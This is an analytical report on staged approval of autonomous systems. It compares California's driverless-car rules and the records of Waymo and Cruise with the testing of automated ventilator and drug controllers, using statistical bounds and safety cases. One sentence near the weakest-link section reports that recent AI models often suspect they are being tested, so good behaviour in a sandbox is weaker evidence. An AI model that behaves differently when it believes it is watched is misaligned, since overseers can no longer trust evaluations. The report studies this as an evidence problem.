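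At every stage the company submits a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk". The company runs the tests itself. The DMV reviews the safety case and can consult outside experts, but Covington notes that the rules don't define unreasonable risk. That makes the standard much harder to check than the FDA's limit on rescues for SEDASYS.

A company needs new approval to drive in new areas, on new types of road, at different hours or more than 15 miles an hour faster. It usually has to drive another 25,000 test miles first. The list of changes that require this approval doesn't include new software versions, so a company can apparently retrain its system without repeating the mileage. A similar rule for ventilators would leave out one of the main changes that a predetermined change control plan is supposed to cover.

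The California DMV adopted these rules on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*). The rules also opened the state to heavy driverless trucks, which need 500,000 miles at each testing stage. The Teamsters union sued over the truck rules (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026), and the DMV issued the first truck-testing permits days later (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026).

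### Waymo's route to public service

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began road testing in 2009 and made its first trip on public roads without a human driver in 2015. By late 2020 its cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, mostly with a trained operator in the driver's seat, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). Waymo also tested in simulation and on closed courses, and was expanding its driverless service around Phoenix, Arizona.

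Ordinary driving produces few emergencies, so Waymo tests them separately. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes tests in which another road user behaves unexpectedly and the software has to avoid a crash or make it less severe. Waymo used these tests before starting driverless service in San Francisco and expanding it in Phoenix. That service initially excluded motorways and parking lots.

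Waymo's published criteria for approving a release are less specific than the tests. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) bases approval on several kinds of evidence and on avoiding unreasonable risk, a phrase that California also leaves undefined. After release, Waymo monitors whether the cars still meet the measures it used for approval. This is a good rule, but outsiders can't apply it without knowing the measures and their limits.

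In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. In September 2026 Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, according to state data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

This history doesn't show that California's new mileage minimums are high enough. Waymo started its San Francisco service under earlier rules, after driving at least 400 times the 50,000 miles that a company must now drive with a test driver. A company that applied as soon as it reached the minimum would have far less experience.

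### How often Waymo's cars crash

According to Waymo (2023), its cars had two collisions serious enough to report to the police in their first million driverless miles. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues examined 7.14 million miles up to October 2023 and found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers.

Waymo's September 2026 update covers 271 million driverless miles. Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the reduction as 82%, which implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Serious crashes fell by 95%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer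 Serious Crashes* (2026).

Waymo itself compares its crash rate with the average human rate on surface streets in the areas where it operates, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent body, also found a large advantage for Waymo. Over roughly 50 million miles, it counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

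The exact size of the advantage calls for some caution. Hughes (2026) argues in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that data on driverless cars is much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The institute's result was different in Austin, Texas, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026).

Results for a single city can rest on very few crashes. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports that a typical driver covering Waymo's Atlanta mileage would have had about 1.2 serious crashes, while Waymo had none. But a driver with exactly the human crash rate would have had about a 30% chance of having none over the same distance. Atlanta supplied only 5.4 million of the 221 million driverless miles Waymo had recorded by March 2026. A ventilator trial with only a few brain-injured patients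 would have the same weakness.

California's minimums are even smaller. At the institute's human crash rate, an ordinary driver would average 0.2 crashes in 50,000 miles, so a clean record over that distance is weak evidence of safety. The testing is probably most useful for showing how the software handles ordinary traffic and how often the test driver has to step in.

Comparing a system with an average human rate also works better on roads than in intensive care. Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers in the same city and on the same type of street, which accounts for much of the difference in risk. Hidden differences between patients, like those that may explain VentPilot's result, are much harder to account for, so a ventilator controller still needs a randomised trial.

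### How Cruise lost its permits

The CPUC allowed Cruise, a General Motors company, to offer paid driverless rides in San Francisco on the same day as Waymo. On 2 October 2023, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

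Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV said the video Cruise showed them ended when the car first stopped, and that the DMV learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection but had not told the officials about the dragging.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, saying that its cars were a danger to the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a driver, so the state had in effect returned it to the first stage. The company later admitted submitting a false report about the crash to federal regulators, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

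The missing information was a safety problem separate from the collision. A regulator can't decide whether a fault is rare, or whether a correction has worked, if the company leaves out the part of the incident that reveals the fault. The current rules require cars to record sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision, but in the Cruise crash the most important seconds came after the impact. For the same reason, a ventilator's log should continue until staff have taken over.

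California can still suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information. It can also impose smaller restrictions, such as limits on fleet size, area or hours of operation, or require a test driver in the car again. Regulators could restrict life-support devices in similar steps. For example, if a ventilator controller failed in patients with brain injuries, they could withdraw it for those patients and require closer supervision for everyone else.

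An immediate suspension would be harder to carry out in a hospital. A robotaxi company can take its cars off the road and leave passengers to find another ride, but patients on a ventilator would still need to breathe, so staff would have to take over the settings or move them to other machines. Before a hospital relies on automatic control, it should therefore check that it has enough staff who can still manage ventilators by hand.

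### When stopping is not safe

The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian during a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer. California's rules define the safe state, a "minimal risk condition", as a stable, stopped condition. Under these rules, a failing car should also move a safe distance from traffic where practicable. Pulling over is usually sensible, but in this case the software was wrong about where the pedestrian was. Testers therefore need to check fallback modes when the system has misunderstood the situation, as well as when a part has failed.

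A driverless car can do harm even when it is stopped. From 2028, California will allow fines of up to $10,000 when one obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). But stopping generally gives people time to decide what to do next.

Stopping a ventilator or a vasopressor pump can start an emergency. SEDASYS was more like a car, because stopping the propofol was normally safe. The useful distinction is therefore whether a machine can be stopped safely, as some medical devices can.

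This makes California's second stage a poor model for ventilators. Remote staff can instruct a car to stay where it is when its software can't handle a situation, but they can't reconnect a breathing tube or ventilate a patient by hand. While someone remains nearby, a developer could safely test whether a controller needs fewer adjustments from staff. Letting that person move further away is a separate change that needs its own evidence.

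### Miles, patients and consent

Waymo also collects experience faster than any intensive care trial could. ACTiVE took more than four and a half years to randomise 1,514 patients. At its September 2026 rate, Waymo completes that many rides in California in about 43 minutes. Its whole fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to CleanTechnica, or 50,000 miles in about two hours.

A ventilated patient provides much more information than a car ride, because ventilation can last for days and bad outcomes, including death, are common. But most patients who die would probably have died however staff controlled the ventilator, and a harmful controller might add only a few deaths to the total. A minimum number of ventilation hours, modeled on a mileage minimum for cars, would not address this problem, because hours on stable patients would count as much as hours on the sickest.

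A passenger can decline a driverless taxi, but a pedestrian can't choose whether to share the street with one. Companies must tell local authorities where and when they will test, and the DMV gives 30 days' public notice before approving driverless deployment. Neither notice amounts to consent from people on the street. California decides on their behalf and requires companies to show that they can pay damages.

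Patients or their families can usually refuse to join a trial, though in an emergency they may get the chance only after treatment has begun. Consent can justify taking part in a trial with an uncertain outcome, particularly if the patient may benefit, but it doesn't make the controller safer. Bench tests, fault tests and close supervision are still necessary before anyone asks a patient to take part.

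Once a controller is in open use, the patient's position is closer to the pedestrian's. A sedated patient in ordinary care rarely chooses the ventilator's mode, and the family may not know it is automatic. Regulators then have to set limits on the patient's behalf, much as California does for pedestrians.

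## How much evidence each stage of access needs

California and Utah use fixed counts of miles or patients, but most of the medical devices reached patients without such counts. The table compares the nine cases, including the evidence that allowed wider access to each system and what its tests left out.

| Case | Connection | Learned? | What opened the next stage | Who could step in | What stayed untested |
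|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army fluid and vasopressor controllers | Closed loop on a bench rig; fluid controllers also in pigs | One vasopressor controller only | Bench results, for the pig studies | Researchers | Injured people, open wounds, many sensor faults |
| Insulin controllers tested on the diabetes simulator | Closed loop | No | Simulated tests alone, for the first human trials | Hospital staff | Changes in insulin response during the day |
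| Learned ventilator policies | Advisory | Yes | Tests on old records, for IntelliLung's hospital study | Clinicians, who choose the settings | Whether following the advice helps patients |
| AI Clinician | Advisory | Yes | Tests on old records, for shadow mode | Nobody needed to, because treating staff did not see the advice | Live advice at a real bedside |
| O2matic PRO100 | Closed loop | Apparently not | An FDA exemption for one trial, after small Danish studies | Ward staff, with a second oximeter | Rare harms, use in ambulances |
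| INTELLiVENT-ASV | Closed loop | No | A CE mark, for ordinary use in Europe | Intensive care staff | Hospitals short of staff, several groups of patients |
| SEDASYS | Automatic reductions, manual increases | No | A 1,000-patient trial, plus conditions | The endoscopy team, with an anaesthesia professional on site | Whether that professional could leave |
| Regulators' sandboxes | No effect on care in the UK; prescribing in Utah | Mostly | Agreement with a regulator, then patient counts in Utah | Physicians in Utah | Any life-support machine |
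| Driverless cars in California | Full control of the car | Largely | Test miles and a safety case | A test driver, then remote staff | Retrained software, which apparently needs no new test miles |

### Learned control has not reached the bedside

As far as the published descriptions show, every device in the table that adjusted a patient's treatment in a closed loop followed fixed rules. The learned systems for life support either gave advice or ran only in bench tests. Driverless cars combine learned software with full control, but a car can usually stop safely. None of the nine cases put a learned system in control of a treatment that staff can't safely switch off. The Army's learned vasopressor controller comes closest, but it has only acted on water in a tube.

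The amount of evidence required also depended less on the danger than one might expect. INTELLiVENT-ASV ventilates people who can't breathe for themselves, and it was in ordinary use in Europe years before a large trial. SEDASYS only sedated fairly healthy people, but the FDA took three years longer than Europe to approve it and attached strict conditions. Much of the difference seems to come from which regulator reviews the device, so a developer can start wherever the requirements are lightest.

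Many of the trials, including those of oxygen control for newborns, measured how well a controller kept its own readings on target. *Oxygen Saturation Targeting in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* describes a combined analysis of 13 trials with 343 patients, in which automatic control kept saturation in range better than manual control. But no study was designed to measure whether the babies did better, and according to the review, a controller may hide a baby's decline by steadily adding oxygen. In *Brain protective ventilation in acute brain injury patients*, which followed 20 patients for three hours on each kind of ventilation, the share of breaths in the best zone was 30.5% with automatic ventilation and 2.7% without it. This result is a good reason for a longer trial, but three hours is too short to show whether patients recover better.

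### The rule of three

Early trials often end without any serious harm, and a simple calculation shows how much that proves. Suppose a harmful event happens in a fraction p of uses, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of no events in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

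p ≈ 3 ÷ n

When none of n patients has had an event, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the event rate at about 3/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is worth using for fewer than about 30 patients. If the true rate were above the bound, at least 95% of trials of that size would have had at least one event. The true rate could also be zero, since a perfectly safe device would produce the same bound.

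| Uses without an event | 95% upper bound on the event rate |
|---|---|
| 100 patients | 3%, or 1 in 33 |
| 152 patients | 2%, or about 1 in 51 |
| 500 patients | 0.6%, or 1 in 167 |
| 30,000 patients | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |
| 275 million miles | 1.09 per 100 million miles |

Nolla's pilot reduces physicians' checks after 100 patients and again after 500. SAVE-O2 AI had 152 patients on automatic oxygen. Even if no harm were seen, these groups would be too small to rule out a harm that affects one patient in 200. To rule out one in 10,000, a trial would need 30,000 patients on the device. ACTiVE randomised about 320 patients a year, half of them to the automatic mode, so enrolling 30,000 on it at that pace would take about 185 years.

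Detecting common harms takes far fewer patients. Carter and Woolson give the example of a cancer drug that permanently damages hearing in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate is now below 31%. A small first trial can therefore catch a controller that often goes wrong. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from a clean result in so few people that a treatment is harmless.

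The last row of the table comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. It found that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers, who were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one could be enough to show that the cars caused no more injuries than human drivers.

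Real systems do have failures, and measuring a failure rate takes even longer than putting a limit on it. To estimate any rare rate to within 20%, testers need to see about 96 events:

(1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96

For road deaths, this means 8.8 billion miles. For a ventilator fault that harms one patient in 1,000, it means about 96,000 patients.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not demonstrate safety against fatal crashes before cars went on sale. At the time, Google's test fleet, which became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles. By September 2026, Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, more than 97% of them since October 2023, when its paid service in San Francisco was already running. The distance was achievable, but mostly in open use. Even then, 275 million miles would give the RAND bound only if nobody had died in a crash along the way.

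The FDA's planned study of SEDASYS, with 7,430 patients, set a much stricter standard than the rule of three. Under that rule, 3,000 patients with no rescues would have been enough to show at 95% confidence that fewer than one patient in 1,000 needed rescue. With one rescue, about 4,750 patients would have been enough.

### Dependent events, new software and selected patients

The calculation assumes that uses are independent. The O2matic can adjust oxygen every second, so 152 patients treated for up to three days could receive about 39 million adjustments. Counting each adjustment as a separate use would give an absurdly low upper bound of one harmful event in 13 million. But a loose sensor affects thousands of adjustments in a row, so the number of independent uses is closer to the number of patients.

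Even patients may not be independent. Suppose 500 patients in five hospitals receive a vasopressor from an automatic pump, and the main danger is that a hospital's pharmacy prepares the drug at double strength. That error would affect every patient in the hospital, so n is five for this danger, and the exact upper bound on the share of hospitals affected is 45%.

The patient count also restarts with each new software version. If 3,000 patients have used three versions of a controller, 1,000 on each, the combined record gives a bound of 1 in 1,000, but the current version's own record gives only 1 in 333. Data from earlier versions are still useful evidence if the change was small, but somebody has to show that it was. This is difficult with a learned controller, because retraining can change how it responds to patients the developer didn't mean to affect.

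A controller can also become less reliable even if its code doesn't change. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a report for the US Air Force, points out that an update to a sensor's software can change the data an AI receives. It adds that AI models cannot reliably detect when their inputs are unlike their training data. A hospital that buys a new brand of oximeter may therefore need to repeat some tests.

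The bound applies only to patients like those in the trial. SAVE-O2 AI excluded most of the people screened, partly to avoid enrolling patients who were about to need stronger support. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety staff also apply the rule of three to subgroups, such as one age group. If a trial includes 20 patients with brain injuries and none has a particular complication, the exact upper bound for that group is still 14%, however many other patients took part.

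Researchers also search for harm more thoroughly in some trials than in others. When a report lists no harmful events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers searched, in how many patients and for how long. SAVE-O2 AI was unblinded, as ReachMD notes, so staff knew which patients were on the controller. If they watched those patients more closely, they may have prevented harm that would happen on an ordinary ward.

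### The weakest-link rule

Counting patients can't make up for a kind of test that nobody did. Singh and colleagues have a rule for combining different kinds of evidence. They grade each kind as absent, weak, moderate or strong. They then list the kinds that a claim about real use depends on, meaning those whose failure would be enough to make the claim invalid. The overall grade is the lowest grade on that list:

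support for the claim = lowest grade among the necessary kinds of evidence

Suppose a company claims its closed-loop ventilator controller is ready for patients. The company has run a million simulated cases on a well-checked lung model, but has never tested the controller's timing on a real ventilator.

| Necessary evidence | Grade |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the simulated lungs | Strong |
| Range of simulated patients and faults | Strong |
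| Timing on the real ventilator | Absent |
| Agreement between simulated and real results | Weak |

The overall grade for the evidence supporting the company's claim is "absent." Another million simulations would not change this, because the overall grade is the lowest of the individual grades. Good timing tests would raise it to "weak," and the company would next need to improve the comparison with real patients.

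A delay in readings can make a good rule dangerous, even when a company has a lot of evidence for it. Suppose the controller raises the oxygen setting by two percentage points every second until saturation recovers. In a simulation with instant readings, it stops at the right moment. On a ward where readings arrive 30 seconds late, it keeps raising the setting for another 30 seconds and adds 60 points too many. The Army's fluid controllers had a milder version of this problem in bench tests when they received only one reading a minute.

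Evidence that is too weak for a broad claim can still support a narrower one. Singh and colleagues describe driving software that succeeds in a simulator with weak timing and no comparison with real roads. The results are strong evidence that the software can handle the simulated scenarios, but weak evidence that it is ready for a city. They also grade a test of an attack detector on a small but real water-treatment plant. The test is strong in six respects, including real equipment and real physical effects, but it is weak evidence about other plants because it covers one plant and one set of attacks. A trial in a single hospital is weak evidence about other hospitals for much the same reason.

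One weakness of the rule is that somebody has to decide which kinds of evidence are necessary, and a developer could get a better grade by leaving one off the list. Singh and colleagues want the list to come from an applicable standard where there is one. For closed-loop medical devices, an obvious starting point is IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard the FDA recommends. The grades are also crude, and specialists in simulation credibility have considered combining scores this way and decided to keep them separate. The rule works best for finding the next test to run and is poor for comparing two products that are both graded "weak".

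Supervision can also change which evidence is necessary. If a clinician at the bedside can correct a late command before it does harm, poor timing alone no longer invalidates the safety claim. But the claim then depends on the clinician, so the company needs to measure how quickly clinicians notice and respond.

Good behaviour in a sandbox is also weaker evidence of good behaviour on a ward when a general-purpose AI suspects it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that recent models often suspect this.

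### A safety case for an imagined ventilator controller

A safety case, like those California requires for driverless cars, starts with the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides that claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. A good one also lists the ways the argument could fail. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites earlier work on safety cases for autonomous vehicles, sepsis treatment and general-purpose AI.

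Some safety cases for general-purpose AI are based on the claim that a model is incapable of a certain harm. A ventilator controller can harm a patient, so its safety case needs evidence that dangerous errors are rare and that something will catch them in time.

The safety argument for each stage also has to specify which patients it covers. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) offers a template for such arguments for medical devices with learned controllers and tries it on an artificial pancreas that uses machine learning to predict glucose. The template treats the patient as part of the control loop, so parts of the argument change with the person or population. An argument that holds for adults with COPD would need new evidence for adults with brain injuries.

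The following plan is illustrative, and its numbers are not recommendations. The hypothetical controller uses machine learning to set oxygen and PEEP for adults with moderate lung injury. A separate unit with fixed rules checks every command before it reaches the ventilator.

| Stage | Main claim | Evidence needed first | When to stop | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench use | Nothing the controller does can reach a patient | Isolated network, working emergency stop, record of every software version | Any unplanned connection to hospital equipment | Not applicable |
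| Supervised use in selected patients | A clinician at the bedside can correct errors before they do lasting harm | Fault and timing tests on the real ventilator, an independent simulator, animal tests, silent mode, measured takeover times | Pause after one serious harm caused by the controller; end the trial after two | New software or sensors: back to the bench |
| Ordinary use | With normal staffing, the controller seriously harms fewer than 1 patient in 500, and deaths do not rise by more than 3 in 100 | 300 supervised patients without serious harm from the controller, then a randomised trial of about 8,000 | Suspend use in any group with an unexplained serious harm | A new patient group, or a marked rise in overrides: back to supervised use |

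The bench stage needs little evidence to begin, because its purpose is to produce evidence. Testers should start with the checking unit, then run the same sensor-fault tests that a fluid controller would need. The simulator should come from a different source than the training data. Animal tests mainly show how PEEP affects the heart. Silent mode then shows whether the controller receives usable data in the hospital that will host the first trial.

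The argument for supervised use is that the controller seldom chooses a dangerous setting, the checking unit blocks settings outside fixed limits, and the clinician corrects the rest. Multiplying the three failure rates would be a mistake, because one fault can defeat more than one safeguard. If the controller chooses a harmful setting within the limits for one patient in 100, and clinicians miss 17% of such errors (the miss rate for unsafe advice in the AI Clinician simulation), about one patient in 590 would be harmed. But if a false oximeter reading causes the error, the clinician may be looking at the same reading and miss nearly every case, which would bring the rate close to one in 100. The safety case therefore needs a measurement the controller doesn't use, such as regular blood tests.

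The first ten patients should start one at a time, so that a fault that affects everyone harms as few people as possible. After that, the stopping rule has to catch a bad controller without rejecting too many good ones. One serious harm would pause the trial, and a second would end it. A controller that seriously harmed 3% of patients would have about an 80% chance of ending the trial within the first 100 patients. One that harmed one in 1,000 would have a 26% chance of causing at least one pause in 300 patients, but only a 4% chance of ending the trial. Any change to the software after a pause would restart the count.

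Three hundred patients without serious harm from the controller would put an upper bound of 1% on the rate of such harm. In this plan, that is enough to let the bedside clinician leave during a randomised trial, but not enough for ordinary use. The trial would use normal staffing and put about 4,000 patients on the controller. Up to three serious harms from the controller would still support the limit of one in 500. A controller exactly at the limit would have about a 4% chance of passing this test, while one that harmed one patient in 2,000 would have about an 86% chance. The trial still needs the comparison with manual care because staff may not recognise that the controller caused a death.

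Monitoring would continue in ordinary use, with overrides counted separately for each patient group. Singh and colleagues point out that operators can mask a system's failures, so a developer should separate what the controller achieved alone from what it achieved with help. If nurses in one hospital begin to override the controller twice as often, that hospital should bring back close supervision immediately and keep it until someone finds out why. The cause could be a new sensor, sicker patients or a problem with the controller.

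### The cost of waiting

If the controller works, all this testing delays its benefit to patients. Suppose it would prevent one death in every 100 patients, and 10,000 patients a year could use it. Each year of delay would then result in 100 preventable deaths. A trial of 8,000 patients would take about 25 years at ACTiVE's pace, and few companies could afford to wait that long.

The argument has merit, but it assumes a survival benefit that neither ACTiVE nor SAVE-O2 AI found. If the imagined controller instead caused one extra death per 100 patients, early release would lead to the same 100 deaths a year, and hospitals might not notice them among the many patients who die anyway.

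According to *AI-Driven and Automated Systems for Continuous Oxygen Saturation Monitoring*, nurses in the 19-patient O2matic trial described the device as safe and as needing much less manual adjustment. On a ward with one nurse for many patients, less adjustment could make the device worth having even without a proven effect on deaths. That would justify an earlier trial on such a ward, comparing the device with the ward's usual staffing.

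Much of the delay is also avoidable. The 25-year estimate assumes seven intensive care units, and 70 similar units could finish in about two and a half years. The diabetes simulator helped researchers design a controller in less than six months, which suggests that the bench stage need not take long. Regulators could also allow limited use while a large trial continues, if every hospital reports harms and overrides from its first patient. Limited use might be reasonable for a low-flow oxygen device after a few hundred patients. The case for waiting is much stronger for a learned vasopressor controller, which could kill someone within minutes and which staff can't simply switch off.
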